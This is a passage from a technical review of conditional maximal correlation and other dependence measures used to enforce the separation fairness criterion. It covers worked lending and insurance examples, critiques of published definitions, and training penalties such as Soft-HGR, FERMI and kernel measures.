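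Right after defining conditional HGR, Sohn and colleagues cite Yu's result that it equals the largest stratum value, which is true of Yu's definition but not of theirs. Requiring mean 0 given Y would fix their definition. The error seems confined to the definition, since their later results use the stratum values.

A different problem arises if f and g can't vary with Y. Grari and colleagues write the functions as f(Ŷ) and g(A), but require mean 0 and variance 1 given every value of the label. Charpentier gives the same definition. For the original lender, f would have to satisfy

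0.8·f(approved) + 0.2·f(refused) = 0 among repayers

0.2·f(approved) + 0.8·f(refused) = 0 among defaulters.

The only solution is f = 0, which doesn't have variance 1, so there is no function to maximize over. The same happens with any yes-or-no decision whose true and false positive rates differ, which includes every yes-or-no decision that helps predict a yes-or-no label.

Even when suitable fixed functions exist, they can miss a violation. Hamman and Dutta's second hiring model approves the qualified candidates of one group and the unqualified candidates of the other. If the groups are equally large and the decision and the group are each coded as 1 or −1, the only functions of each variable that meet the conditions are the coding itself and its negative. Their correlation is 1 among qualified candidates and −1 among unqualified ones, or the reverse, so the average is 0 even though the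 decision and the label together determine every candidate's group. If g can change sign with the label, the average becomes 1, as it should.

The formula that Grari and colleagues print conditions the average on the label, so the average has one value per stratum, but the formula includes no rule for combining these values. If we read it as a separate HGR for each label value, this removes the problems and any doubt about their proposition that a value of zero implies separation. Their training method already uses a separate pair of functions for each label value.

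Yu gives a milder example involving ordinary correlation. Two variables have correlation η in each of two equally large strata. The first variable has variance 1 in one stratum and 4 in the other, while the second has variance 4 and then 1. In each stratum the covariance is 2η, and each variable's variance averages 2.5 across the strata. Dividing the average covariance by the square root of the product of the average variances gives 0.8η, which is lower than the correlation in either stratum. Rescaling the variables separately in each stratum restores η.

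Grari and colleagues also propose FairQuant, a simpler measure for continuous attributes. It sorts people by the attribute into 50 groups of equal size and averages the absolute differences between each group's mean prediction and the overall mean. Their version for separation calculates the group means separately for each label value but, as printed, still subtracts the mean of the full sample. A lender whose predictions are perfect satisfies separation but would get a nonzero score. In the loan example, which has two groups instead of 50, this lender predicts 1 for everyone who would repay and 0 for everyone else, and the full-sample mean is 0.45. The measure is then (0.55 + 0.45)/2 = 0.5. Subtracting the mean for each label value instead gives 0.

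Merging strata can also cause errors. Grari and colleagues describe a common practice of merging rare claim counts, so that the label becomes 0, 1, or 2 or more. Suppose half the young drivers in the merged stratum made two claims and half made three, while 90% of the older drivers made two and 10% made three. An insurer charges a high premium after three claims and a standard one after two, regardless of age. Separation holds when the label is the exact claim count. In the merged stratum, 50% of young drivers and 10% of older drivers pay the high premium, and if the age groups are equally large, HGR is 0.436. Merging creates this violation because it groups drivers who made different numbers of claims. It can also hide a real violation if unequal treatment within the original strata offsets the difference in claim counts between the age groups.

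### Three predictors of a normally distributed outcome

With normally distributed variables, we can calculate conditional HGR exactly and see how it differs from the unconditional measure. Let A, E₁ and E₂ be independent standard normal variables, and let

X = A + E₁ and Y = X + E₂.

For example, A could measure how young a driver is, E₁ could measure other differences in risk, and E₂ could be luck. Then X is the driver's expected claims cost and Y is the actual cost, both on a standardised scale. Suppose the insurer knows X and A, and considers three predictions: X, X − A/2 and X − A. The first keeps the full effect of age, the second removes half of it, and the third removes all of it.

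For jointly normal variables, conditional HGR is the absolute value of the partial correlation, as both Ardestanizadeh and colleagues and Yu prove. Writing r for ordinary correlation, this is

|r(Ŷ,A) − r(Ŷ,Y)·r(A,Y)| / √( (1 − r(Ŷ,Y)²)·(1 − r(A,Y)²) ).

For the prediction X, the three correlations are 0.707, 0.816 and 0.577, and the formula gives 0.236/0.471 = 0.5. The method of combining strata doesn't matter here, because the correlation between Ŷ and A is the same at every value of Y.

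| Prediction | HGR with A | Conditional HGR given Y | Squared correlation with Y | Criterion satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.707 | 0.5 | 0.667 | Sufficiency |
| X − A/2 | 0.447 | 0 | 0.600 | Separation |
| X − A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.333 | Demographic parity |

X satisfies sufficiency because once we know a driver's expected cost, the actual cost depends only on luck, which is unrelated to age. It violates separation because among drivers with the same actual cost, the young ones get higher predictions. A young driver with high claims probably had a high expected cost, whereas an older driver with the same claims is more likely to have been unlucky.

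X − A errs in the opposite direction. Among drivers with equal claims, the young ones now get lower predictions, and the partial correlation is −0.5 instead of 0.5. The conditional HGR is the same in both cases because HGR has no sign.

More generally, the covariance of X − cA with A, given Y, is (1 − 2c)/3. This is zero only at c = 1/2, so removing half the effect of age is the only correction of this form that satisfies separation. The right fraction depends on how predictable the outcome is. If luck has variance σ² instead of 1, then c = σ²/(1 + σ²). When σ² is close to 0, X predicts the outcome almost perfectly and needs almost no correction. As σ² grows, c approaches 1, and the prediction that satisfies separation approaches the one that satisfies demographic parity. This matches the earlier insurance example, in which the insurer could pass on very little of the difference in expected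 costs because its device predicted claims poorly.

### Equalized residuals

In regression, a model can satisfy "equalized residuals" without satisfying separation. Equalized residuals requires the prediction error R = Y − Ŷ to be independent of A, which means that the model is wrong by similar amounts at every age. The prediction X meets this requirement because its residual, E₂, is random and independent of age, but its conditional HGR is 0.5, and separation requires 0.

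Separation is equivalent to R ⊥ A | Y, because once we know the label Y, knowing the prediction is the same as knowing the residual R. Equalized residuals requires R ⊥ A, without conditioning on Y. For example, luck (the residual) and age are independent among all drivers, but not among drivers with the same claims cost, where the young ones tend to have been luckier.

Separation doesn't imply equalized residuals either. The prediction X − A/2 satisfies separation, but its residual is A/2 + E₂, whose correlation with A is 0.447. Rescaling a prediction also changes its residuals but can't affect separation. An insurer that plots its errors against age and finds no pattern has good evidence that its predictions aren't systematically too high or too low for any age group, but it hasn't tested whether drivers of different ages with the same claims get the same distribution of predictions.

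### From scores to decisions

If a score satisfies separation, so does any decision that applies the same threshold to everyone. Conditional HGR extends this to scores that violate separation. Let D be a decision based on the score Ŷ, possibly with some randomness that doesn't depend on the group. For the maximum version, Yu proves that

HGR(D,A|Y) ≤ HGR(D,Ŷ|Y) · HGR(Ŷ,A|Y).

The first factor on the right is at most 1, so the decision's conditional HGR can't exceed the score's. If an insurer refuses every driver whose X is above a fixed threshold, the conditional HGR of the refusals is at most 0.5, whatever the threshold. The bound doesn't apply when groups have different thresholds, because the decision then also depends on A.

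By the same reasoning, a prediction computed only from certain features can't have a higher conditional HGR than those features have together. The same holds for unconditional HGR, and Sohn and colleagues use that version to argue against removing all dependence on the protected attribute from the data before training. Doing so would guarantee demographic parity for every model trained on the data, but would also remove dependence that a particular prediction might never have used. They instead penalise the prediction's dependence on the attribute, using conditional HGR when the aim is separation.

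Unlike mutual information, HGR has no exact chain rule. Yu proves only an inequality:

1 − HGR(Ŷ,(A,Y))² ≥ (1 − HGR(Ŷ,Y)²) · (1 − HGR(Ŷ,A|Y)²).

For the prediction X in the normal example, both sides equal 0.25, but they can differ in other cases. An analyst therefore can't split a model's total HGR into a useful part and a part that violates separation, the way Xu splits bits.

### Conditioning on something other than the label

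The definitions still work if the true label Y is replaced with a factor L that is considered a legitimate reason for treating people differently, such as a driver's mileage. HGR(Ŷ,A|L) is zero exactly when Ŷ ⊥ A | L, a criterion known as conditional demographic parity. Charpentier classes criteria of this kind as extensions of demographic parity that add further variables. An analyst can use this measure to test an insurer's claim that mileage explains why its premiums vary with age.

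Conditional demographic parity can disagree with separation. The income lender's decision depends only on income, so it is the same for all applicants with the same income, and HGR given income is 0. But the lender's HGR given the label is 0.625, the highest in the table above. Which result matters depends on whether low income is an acceptable reason to refuse someone who would repay.

One advantage of conditioning on a factor such as income is that the lender knows it for every applicant, including those it refused, so it can calculate HGR given income over all of them.

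The drawback is that the result depends on which features the analyst accepts as legitimate. In the extreme case where L includes every feature the model uses, any model that doesn't use A directly has a conditional HGR of zero, even if its features include ZIP codes and surnames. The test then confirms only that the model satisfies fairness through unawareness.

Yu points out that conditioning on a further variable can raise maximal correlation as well as lower it. For example, the prediction X − A has an HGR of 0 with age among all drivers, but 0.5 among drivers with the same claims cost. An analyst could also condition on Y and L together to check whether drivers with the same claims and the same mileage get the same distribution of premiums at every age. Neither this requirement nor separation implies the other.

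## How is conditional maximal correlation estimated and reduced during training?

A model that aims only at accuracy usually violates separation, as the insurer's expected cost X did in the normal example. One remedy is to add a fairness penalty to the training loss, so that the model's parameters θ minimise

L(θ) + λ · D(Ŷ;A|Y).

L measures prediction error and D measures conditional dependence, for example using conditional HGR or the conditional chi-squared divergence. λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and separation.

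Suppose the insurer in that example predicts b·(X − cA), where A is the driver's age, and chooses b and c to minimise the mean squared error plus λ times the squared conditional HGR.

| λ | Share of the age effect removed (c) | Mean squared error | Conditional HGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.06 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.17 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.496 | 1.20 | 0.004 |

At λ = 1, the squared penalty cuts the violation by more than half and raises the error by only 6%. It never removes the violation completely, because a square is almost flat near zero. If the insurer penalises conditional HGR without squaring it, any λ above about 0.83 gives exact separation in this example, with an error of 1.20.

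This insurer knows the whole distribution, but a real training algorithm has to estimate D from a sample, re-estimate it whenever the model changes, and work out how each parameter affects it. The methods below differ mainly in how they do this.

### A density grid in each stratum

The density grid of Mary and colleagues needs only a small change to work for separation. With a binary label, the algorithm splits each batch by true label and computes a chi-squared divergence for each label value, using a separate grid. It then combines the divergences, multiplies the result by λ, adds the prediction loss, and adjusts the model's parameters to lower the total.

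The method needs no second model, because the penalty is an explicit formula in the predictions. Its weakness is the amount of computation, which grows with the number of grid points times the number of people. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 50 points per axis, a grid for Ŷ and A has 2,500 points. A continuous label adds a third axis, for 125,000 points.

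### A pair of networks for each label value

Grari and colleagues replace the grid with paired neural networks, one pair for each value of the label. In each step, the algorithm groups the batch by label and updates each pair to raise the estimate of HGR in its stratum. It then updates the pricing model to lower the prediction loss plus λ times the mean of these estimates. Training two sets of parameters toward opposing goals is called adversarial training.

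The correlation estimate is unreliable for rare labels. Suppose the number of claims per driver follows a Poisson distribution with mean 0.1. Only 0.47% of drivers then make two or more claims, so a batch of 512 contains two or three of them on average. If it contains exactly two, standardising any two different outputs gives 1 and −1, so the networks can reach a correlation of 1 whatever the drivers' ages and premiums are. Separate strata for two, three and four claims would be even smaller, so they are merged under the label "2 or more". The plain mean over the three strata gives this merged stratum the same weight as each of the others.

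Grari and colleagues also change the pricing model. Insurers traditionally condense the address and the type of car into a few risk scores, and then fit a premium to those scores and the driver's other features. If the penalty applies only to the premium model, the scores may already mix useful information about risk with information about the protected attribute, and the model can lose the risk information while removing the information about the protected attribute. Grari and colleagues therefore train one network that produces the geographic score, the car score and the premium together, with the penalty acting on all three.

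### What a continuous label changes

When Y is a cost or a crime rate, almost every stratum contains at most one case, so an algorithm has to pool cases with different labels.

The simplest way to condition on Y is to divide it into bins, but wide bins change the criterion. In the normal example, the prediction X − A/2 satisfies separation. But if an analyst splits drivers into two bins, with above-average and below-average claims costs, the prediction has a correlation of 0.23 with age within each bin. Reducing that to zero would require removing 73% of the age effect instead of 50%. With a single bin the figure is 100%, so wider bins move the target from separation towards demographic parity. Bins half a standard deviation wide reduce the spurious correlation to about 0.02, but each contains far fewer drivers.

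Smoothing has a similar effect, because placing a bell curve on each label amounts to conditioning on a noisy copy of that label. If the curves are 0.3 standard deviations wide, X − A/2 appears to have a conditional correlation of about 0.07 with age.

A third option is to add the label as an input to both functions, giving f(Ŷ,Y) and g(A,Y), so that one pair of networks covers every label value. Both functions must still have mean 0 at each value of Y. If the label is continuous, the analyst would need another regression to estimate those means.

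### The difference of two unconditional terms

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *A Maximal Correlation Framework for Fair Machine Learning*, avoid both the bins and the extra regression. They start from the chain rule for mutual information,

I(F;A|Y) = I(F;(A,Y)) − I(F;Y),

where F stands for the features that the model computes from X just before its final prediction. Both terms on the right are unconditional, and the label enters the first one as an ordinary variable paired with A. Lee and colleagues then replace each mutual information with Soft-HGR, the relaxed form of HGR:

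Soft-HGR(U,V) = max E[f(U)·g(V)] − ½ tr(Cov[f(U)]·Cov[g(V)]).

Here f and g each output k numbers with mean 0, f·g is the sum of the products of matching outputs, and tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. Ordinary HGR is about a single pair of functions. Soft-HGR looks for the k strongest pairs, or "modes". Its second term replaces the requirement that the outputs have variance 1 and be uncorrelated with one another, which is awkward to enforce in a neural network. The model minimises

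L + λ · [Soft-HGR(F,(A,Y)) − Soft-HGR(F,Y)].

Lee and colleagues take one gradient step on the model, then five on the networks that estimate the two Soft-HGR terms, and repeat.

Whether this penalty enforces separation depends on the number of modes. For discrete variables, maximising Soft-HGR is equivalent to finding the best rank-k approximation of Witsenhausen's matrix Q with its constant direction removed. The maximum is half the sum of the k largest remaining squared singular values. With all the modes, that is half the chi-squared divergence, and the penalty becomes

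½ · [χ²(F;(A,Y)) − χ²(F;Y)].

To see when this is zero, write φ for a value of F and use the identity

1 + χ²(F;W) = Σ E[P(φ|W)²] / P(φ),

where the sum runs over all values φ. Within a stratum, the average of P(φ|A,Y) over the groups is P(φ|Y). The difference of the two averaged squares is therefore a variance, and the penalty equals

½ · Σ E[(P(φ|A,Y) − P(φ|Y))²] / P(φ).

No term can be negative, so the total is zero only if P(φ|A,Y) = P(φ|Y) for every feature value, group and label. F and A are then conditionally independent given Y, so any prediction computed from F alone satisfies separation.

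With one mode, the penalty is only

½ · [HGR(F,(A,Y))² − HGR(F,Y)²],

and this can vanish while dependence remains. Suppose the features determine the label. Then HGR(F,Y) is 1, HGR(F,(A,Y)) is also 1, and the penalty is 0 no matter what else the features contain. For instance, F could record both the label and the group, and so reveal the group completely within every stratum. If the label and the group are both yes-or-no variables, the full penalty for these features is 1.

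This can happen even when the features don't determine the label. Suppose F consists of two normal variables, F₁ and F₂. F₁ has a correlation of 0.9 with the label, F₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with the attribute, and the pair (F₁,Y) is independent of the pair (F₂,A). HGR over independent pairs is the largest of the separate values, so HGR(F,(A,Y)) and HGR(F,Y) are both 0.9. The penalty is therefore 0, although the features have an HGR of 0.8 with the attribute in every stratum. Adding a second mode doesn't help, because the next strongest correlation, 0.81, is between the squares of F₁ and Y. The correlation of 0.8 with the attribute appears only in the third mode.

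If the networks aren't fully trained, each estimate is lower than the highest value obtainable on the training data. An algorithm that subtracts one such estimate from another can therefore get a result that is too high, too low, or even negative.

### Tests on COMPAS, Adult, and Communities and Crime

For discrete data, Lee and colleagues need no neural networks. They build one matrix like Q for the label and the input features, and another for the label and group together. They then look for the k feature functions that maximise the sum of squared correlations with the label, minus λ times the corresponding sum for the label and group. The eigenvectors of a single matrix give the exact solution. When dependence is weak, this approximately maximises

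(1 − λ) · I(F;Y) − λ · I(F;A|Y),

so λ has to stay below 1, or nothing would reward accuracy.

Lee and colleagues tested this version on two datasets, using 80% of each for training and 20% for testing. On COMPAS, the model predicted reoffending from the severity of the charge, the number of prior crimes and the age category. The protected attribute was race, limited to black and white defendants. On Adult, which contains US census records, the model predicted whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year using only age in decades and years of education, and the protected attribute was gender.

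On both datasets, the method greatly reduced the difference in true positive rates compared with logistic regression, at similar accuracy. On Adult, it also outperformed an adversarial method that trains a second model to predict the attribute. But the difference in true positive rates measures only equal opportunity, so these results don't show how the method affected false positives.

They also observed that changing λ moved accuracy and fairness over a narrower range for separation than for demographic parity, and attributed this to the limit on λ. The limit can't fully explain this, because the relative weight λ/(1 − λ) still takes every positive value as λ goes from 0 to 1. The data, or the values of λ they tried, may matter more.

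The Communities and Crime dataset provides a test with continuous variables. Each record describes one US community, and the task is to predict its violent crime rate. Lee and colleagues used 121 statistics as features and the percentage of black residents as the protected attribute. They trained on 1,794 communities and tested on 200. They compared Soft-HGR with the chi-squared grid of Mary and colleagues on a neural network with a hidden layer of 50 nodes, varying λ for each method.

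In one experiment in the 2020 preprint *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning*, Soft-HGR did better on mutual information but not on HGR. The researchers estimated conditional mutual information from each community's nearest neighbours in the data. They took the HGR estimate from Mary and colleagues, so it may favour the chi-squared penalty. The 2022 journal version reports only the mutual information results, so it does not show that Soft-HGR's advantage depends on the measure.

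The difference in speed is clearer. Soft-HGR took seconds per iteration, the chi-squared grid took just under a minute, and Soft-HGR ran about five times faster overall. But the networks in this experiment had a single output, so they used one mode, and the features came from a layer of 50 nodes. The penalty could therefore miss dependence in the way described above.

In another experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a network on the full training set without the penalty, then took five more gradient steps with it, using only ten communities. This setup imitates a company that knows the protected attribute for very few people. Soft-HGR reduced the violation and increased error slightly, while the chi-squared version left accuracy far from its original level. Ten communities are too few to estimate any form of HGR reliably, so the outcome may depend on which ten were sampled.

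### Training with very small batches

Large neural networks learn from small batches, and a chi-squared estimate from a small batch is biased. In a batch of one person, the table of predictions and groups has only one occupied column, so the estimated divergence is 0 whatever the model predicts, and the penalty has no effect. In slightly larger batches, the estimate is too high. If a stratum contains eight people, with both groups and both yes-or-no decisions present, the estimate averages 1/7, or about 0.14, even when decisions are independent of the group and the true divergence is 0.

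Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues (2021), in *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*, remove this bias with an algorithm called FERMI. Their penalty is the chi-squared divergence in each stratum, weighted by the size of the stratum. The difficulty is that the divergence contains ratios of probabilities, and the average of a ratio over many batches differs from the ratio of the averages. For positive q, though, a ratio of the form p²/q can be rewritten as

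p²/q = max over w of (2wp − w²q),

with the maximum at w = p/q. For a fixed w, the right-hand side has no ratio. Applying this to every combination of prediction, group and label gives

χ²(Ŷ;A|Y) = max Σ [2w·P(ŷ,a,y)/√P(a|y) − w²·P(ŷ,y)] − 1,

with a separate weight w for each combination. The loan example needs eight weights. The model can't change P(a|y), so the algorithm computes it once from the full dataset. Everything else is an average over people, and even one randomly drawn person gives an unbiased estimate of it.

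For each batch, FERMI then updates the model to lower the prediction loss plus λ times the expression in brackets, and updates the weights to raise that expression. To enforce equal opportunity instead of separation, it leaves out the strata that equal opportunity doesn't cover.

Lowy and colleagues prove that this procedure converges for any batch size if the loss is smooth and every group contains some people. The expected gradient falls below ε after a number of steps proportional to at most 1/ε⁵, and a larger λ requires more steps. The procedure is guaranteed to reach a point where small changes bring little improvement, but this may not be the best possible model. A second theorem extends the guarantee from the training data to the population if the sample is large enough, but it doesn't give the required size. The method needs a finite number of groups and classes, so an insurer would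 have to divide age into bands to use it.

Their paper also mistakenly gives the chi-squared divergence as an upper bound on HGR, when it is an upper bound on squared HGR. The original lender, with an HGR of 0.180 and a divergence of 0.0325, is a counterexample to the printed bound. Under the correct bound, a penalty of 0.01 guarantees an average HGR across strata of at most 0.1, not 0.01.

### How FERMI performed

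Lowy and colleagues tested FERMI for separation with logistic regression on three datasets: Adult, COMPAS, and German Credit, which classifies 1,000 bank customers as good or bad risks. Adult has about 32,000 records for training and 16,000 for testing, with 14 features that include gender. In a model with no penalty, only three features had larger weights than gender. A model retrained without gender was still highly biased, which shows that other features can act as proxies for it.

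The FERMI experiments used all the training data in each step and varied λ between 0 and 10,000. They measured violations by the largest difference in prediction rates rather than the chi-squared divergence, so that FERMI wasn't judged only on the quantity it minimises. Compared with methods that alter the data, the training or the outputs, FERMI gave the best trade-off between test error and violation on all three datasets. The results for COMPAS and German Credit are averages over ten random splits, while those for Adult come from the single standard split and have no confidence intervals.

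It isn't clear why FERMI did better in these comparisons. With two groups and a yes-or-no prediction, the chi-squared divergence equals squared HGR, so the methods of Mary and colleagues and of Baharlouei and colleagues have the same objective as FERMI. Bias from small batches can't explain the gap either when every method uses the full dataset. Lowy and colleagues suggest that their estimate of the objective and their solver are better, and leave a full explanation to later work.

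The evidence about small batches is more direct, though much of it concerns demographic parity. One experiment on the Adult dataset compared each method with a naive baseline that replaces a random share of the predictions with the majority class. With one person per batch, only FERMI beat this baseline. With four people per batch, FERMI came close to its results on the full dataset. In another test, with batches of 128, the training loss settled for FERMI but not for Mary and colleagues' method.

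In one experiment relevant to separation, a neural network classified online comments as toxic or not, and violations were measured as the difference in false positive rates between comments about Christians and those about Muslims or Jews. FERMI and a kernel-based method called MinDiff performed similarly with batches of 128, but FERMI did better with batches of 16.

Lowy and colleagues also divided the crime rates in the Communities and Crime dataset into high, medium and low, and treated up to 18 yes-or-no attributes as protected at once. At a fixed violation of equal opportunity, FERMI had the lowest test error, and its lead grew with the number of attributes. But 18 such attributes define 262,144 possible groups, and the dataset has about 2,000 communities, so more than 99% of those groups are empty. A low measured violation is weak evidence of equal treatment when most of the occupied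 groups contain only a few communities.

A lender that knows the protected attribute for only some applicants can still use FERMI. When Lowy and colleagues hid gender for 90% of the Adult training data, FERMI's trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity was only slightly worse than with complete data, while the other methods barely beat the naive baseline. They hid the values completely at random, but real applicants who withhold such information may differ from those who provide it.

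*Stochastic Differentially Private and Fair Learning* (2022) combines the same penalty with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can influence the trained model. Replacing the penalty's probabilities with conditional ones adapts it to equalized odds, as in FERMI.

### Changing the data instead of the model

All these methods require control over the final model's training. An organisation that shares data with others doesn't have that control. Sohn and colleagues therefore use an HGR penalty to train a map that alters the data, so that models others later train on the altered data will be fairer.

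The map has two parts. One changes a person's features, using the original features and the protected attribute. The other, which is optional, changes the label too. Training involves two nested problems:

1. For the current map, fit an "upstream" model to the altered data for accuracy alone, without giving it the protected attribute.
2. Adjust the map to lower the upstream model's error plus λ times the HGR between its predictions and the attribute (conditional HGR for separation), while keeping the altered features and labels within set distances of the originals.

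Allowing the map to change labels makes the problem easier, because it can produce labels that are both predictable and less dependent on the attribute, but it lowers accuracy on the true labels. It also prevents a user who receives only the altered labels from checking separation, since they can test whether predictions are independent of the attribute given the altered labels but not given the true ones.

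Sohn and colleagues also study whether an improvement for the upstream model carries over to other people's models. Their theorem, written for unconditional HGR, assumes that the upstream model is flexible enough to imitate any of the others and that predictions don't change abruptly with the features. Under these assumptions, another model's reduction in HGR is at least the upstream model's reduction minus several terms, one of which is √(2 − 2ρ), where ρ is the HGR between the two models' predictions.

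That term is large unless the models nearly agree. Even if all the other terms are zero, an upstream reduction of 0.5 guarantees some improvement downstream only if ρ is above 0.875. Sohn and colleagues also derive a condition based on how well each model predicts the altered label. In the same case, if both models predict that label equally well, each model's HGR with it must be about 0.97. Few real prediction tasks allow that, so the theorem is more useful for understanding what helps an improvement carry over than for assuring a data provider that it will.

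Their experiments are more encouraging than the guarantee. In a simulation with two groups whose outcomes followed different curves, they trained a random forest, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour model on the altered data. All three balanced error and fairness better than when trained on data from two methods that make the features themselves independent of the group. They measured fairness by the difference in average predictions between the groups, which is the weak form of demographic parity. They also report that, on benchmark tables and images, the trade-off varied less across downstream models than with competing methods.

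Sohn and colleagues apply the map to the test data as well as the training data, so using it requires knowing the protected attribute of new people too. A lender can train on an altered dataset without seeing anyone's group, but someone who knows each new applicant's group has to transform the application before the model scores it.

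## Which other measures of conditional dependence can enforce separation?

A fairness penalty can use any measure of conditional dependence, D(Ŷ;A|Y), that is zero only under separation. Conditional HGR requires a search over functions, which can be slow and unstable. Some alternatives use a formula instead, and others search for something easier to find.

### Conditional mutual information

The obvious candidate is I(Ŷ;A|Y) itself. When the label and the attribute each take a limited number of values, Xu computes it directly from every batch, using the form

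I(Ŷ;A|Y) = Σ P(y) Σ P(a|y) · KL( P(ŷ|a,y) ‖ P(ŷ|y) ).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p·log(p/q), measures how far the distribution p is from q. The algorithm averages the model's predicted probabilities within each group of a stratum, uses this divergence to compare each average with that of the whole stratum, and adds up the weighted results. This "plug-in" estimate is an explicit formula, so training needs no second model.

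The altered lender approves 80% of group a's repayers and 60% of group b's. Its divergence among repayers is 0.0220 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), and repayers make up 45% of applicants, so I(Ŷ;A|Y) is 0.0099 nats.

Xu proves that a small conditional mutual information limits how much dependence any auditor with bounded tests can find. The auditor chooses a function of the prediction and a function of the attribute, both with values between −1 and 1 and mean 0 in each stratum. The size of their covariance, averaged over the strata, is then at most √(2·I(Ŷ;A|Y)), with information in nats. For the altered lender, this limit is 0.141, but the largest covariance any such pair reaches is 0.041. Because of the square root, guaranteeing a limit of 0.01 would require the information to be at most 0.00005 nats.

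As printed, the theorem has the same flaw as Grari and colleagues' definition of conditional HGR, because its functions can't vary with the label. But Xu's proof treats each stratum separately, so it also covers functions that do vary.

A more serious limitation is that the penalty compares only average predicted probabilities. It is zero whenever the groups have the same average within each stratum, even if their distributions differ. For example, all repayers in group a could score 0.7, while those in group b score 0.5 or 0.9 equally often. A zero penalty guarantees separation if the lender approves each applicant at random with a probability equal to the score, but not if the lender uses a threshold.

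Xu's experiments include both kinds of decision. They measure violations by the average of the gaps in false positive and false negative rates, and compare methods by AUC. With random decisions and a gap of at most one percentage point, the best results were:

| Dataset (label; attribute) | Xu's penalty | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income; gender) | 0.793 | 0.736 |
| COMPAS (reoffending; race) | 0.697 | 0.688 |
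| Bank (opens a deposit; marital status) | 0.880 | 0.623 |
| CelebA (smiling in a photo; gender) | 0.894 | 0.500 |

The advantage mostly disappears under looser limits. When a gap of up to five points was allowed, a competing method did slightly better on Adult (0.801 against 0.798) and COMPAS (0.703 against 0.697), and the best competitor on CelebA did nearly as well. Adult also left little to correct, since a network trained without gender or any penalty had a gap of 1.2 points and an AUC of 0.793.

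The gap can be larger when decisions are made with a threshold than when they are random. On COMPAS, the model trained with λ = 0.7 had a gap of 0.7 points under random decisions. Once Xu applied a threshold, the setting with the highest AUC that kept the gap within five points was λ = 1, which gives accuracy no weight and had an AUC of 0.525. On CelebA, the penalty reached a gap of 0.4 points with random decisions and an AUC of 0.894, but with thresholds only a useless model stayed within two points. Xu points out that thresholding can hide dependence that remains in the probabilities, but these results suggest that it can also expose dependence that the penalty missed.

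The fifth test used the American Community Survey (ACS), with 20 occupations as labels and nine racial groups. The penalty needed no changes. With I(Ŷ;A|Y) limited to 0.005 nats, the penalty's average AUC was 0.600, and the best competitor's was 0.590. This difference is smaller than the variation between runs. The main version of the dataset has 2,576 people for 180 combinations of occupation and race, so each test fold had about three people per combination.

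Small samples also bias the estimate. If n people receive definite predictions, the plug-in estimate is too high by about

K_Y · (K_Ŷ − 1) · (K_A − 1) / (2n) nats,

where each K is a number of possible values. With yes-or-no variables and 500 people, that is 0.002 nats. For the ACS task it would be 0.59 nats even with the whole dataset, over a hundred times the limit of 0.005. Averaging probabilities is less noisy than counting definite predictions, so this figure doesn't apply to Xu's measurements. But it does mean that an auditor with the same data couldn't confirm such a low value for the occupations that the model would actually assign.

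Xu's ablation on this task shows that the method also depends on scaling. The training objective divides the prediction loss and the penalty by the sizes of their gradients so that neither dominates. Without this scaling, the models covered a much narrower range and predicted less well.

### Kernel measures

The plug-in estimate needs several people in each combination of label and group, so it can't handle continuous variables, but kernel measures can. A kernel is a formula for the similarity of two values, such as exp(−(u − u′)²/2σ²), where the bandwidth σ sets how close two values must be to count as similar. It equals the inner product of φ(u) and φ(u′), where φ(u) is a usually infinite list of features of u. Covariances between the features of Ŷ and those of A capture nonlinear dependence. With a suitable kernel, such as the one above, these covariances are all zero only if Ŷ and A are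 independent.

Fukumizu and colleagues extended this to conditional dependence with the conditional covariance operator,

Σ_ŶA|Y = Σ_ŶA − Σ_ŶY · Σ_YY⁻¹ · Σ_YA,

where each Σ is a table of covariances between features. It subtracts the part of the covariance that the label explains, as a partial correlation does. The result is the average of the covariances within the strata, and that average can be zero when separation fails. In Hamman and Dutta's second hiring model, for example, the covariances among qualified and unqualified candidates are equal and opposite. Attaching the label to one of the variables, for instance by replacing A with the pair (A,Y), prevents this cancellation.

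Park and Muandet's Hilbert–Schmidt conditional independence criterion (HSCIC) avoids the cancellation by measuring each stratum separately. At label value y it is

‖ E[φ(Ŷ)⊗χ(A) | y] − E[φ(Ŷ) | y]⊗E[χ(A) | y] ‖²,

where χ(A) lists the features of A and ⊗ multiplies every feature in one list by every feature in the other. With a continuous label, an analyst estimates each of the three conditional averages by regression on Y. Two of them involve the prediction, so the algorithm has to repeat those regressions whenever the model changes.

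CIRCE, from Pogodin and colleagues, needs only the regression of χ(A) on Y. Writing ψ(Y) for the features of the label, it measures

‖ E[ φ(Ŷ) ⊗ ψ(Y) ⊗ (χ(A) − E[χ(A)|Y]) ] ‖².

The saving is possible because computing the covariance of two variables requires subtracting the mean from only one of them. Once χ(A) has mean 0 in each stratum, subtracting the mean of φ(Ŷ) as well would change the average product by that mean times 0.

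The altered lender illustrates this. If group a is coded as 1 and group b as 0, the mean among repayers is 2/3, because two thirds of them are in group a. Subtracting that mean gives +1/3 for each repayer in group a and −2/3 for each in group b. The lender approves 480 repayers in group a and 180 in group b, so the covariance between approval and group among repayers is (480 × 1/3 − 180 × 2/3)/900 = 0.044. Among defaulters the sum is 0. The factor ψ(Y) separates the strata so that violations in opposite directions can't cancel.

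A and Y don't change during training, so an analyst can fit the regression of A on Y once, beforehand, using all available cases. In the normal example of the insurer, E[A|Y] is Y/3. The prediction X − A/2, which satisfies separation, has zero covariance with A − Y/3, and an analyst can check this without sorting drivers into bins.

With this shortcut, errors in the regression stay in the penalty throughout training. If the error in the estimate of E[χ(A)|Y] varies with Y, any useful prediction will be correlated with it, and the model can reduce the penalty by becoming less accurate. Kernel measures also require choosing a bandwidth, and their computation grows with the square of the batch size because they compare every pair of people in a batch.

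### Distance covariance within classes

Distance covariance avoids the choice of bandwidth. It checks whether people who are far apart on one variable also tend to be far apart on the other:

DC(A,R) = E[|A−A′|·|R−R′|] + E|A−A′|·E|R−R′| − 2·E[|A−A′|·|R−R″|].

The primes mark values from other, independently chosen people. DC is zero exactly when A and R are independent, provided that both have finite variance. Either variable can be a list of several numbers. DC is closely related to the kernel measures because distances can define a kernel.

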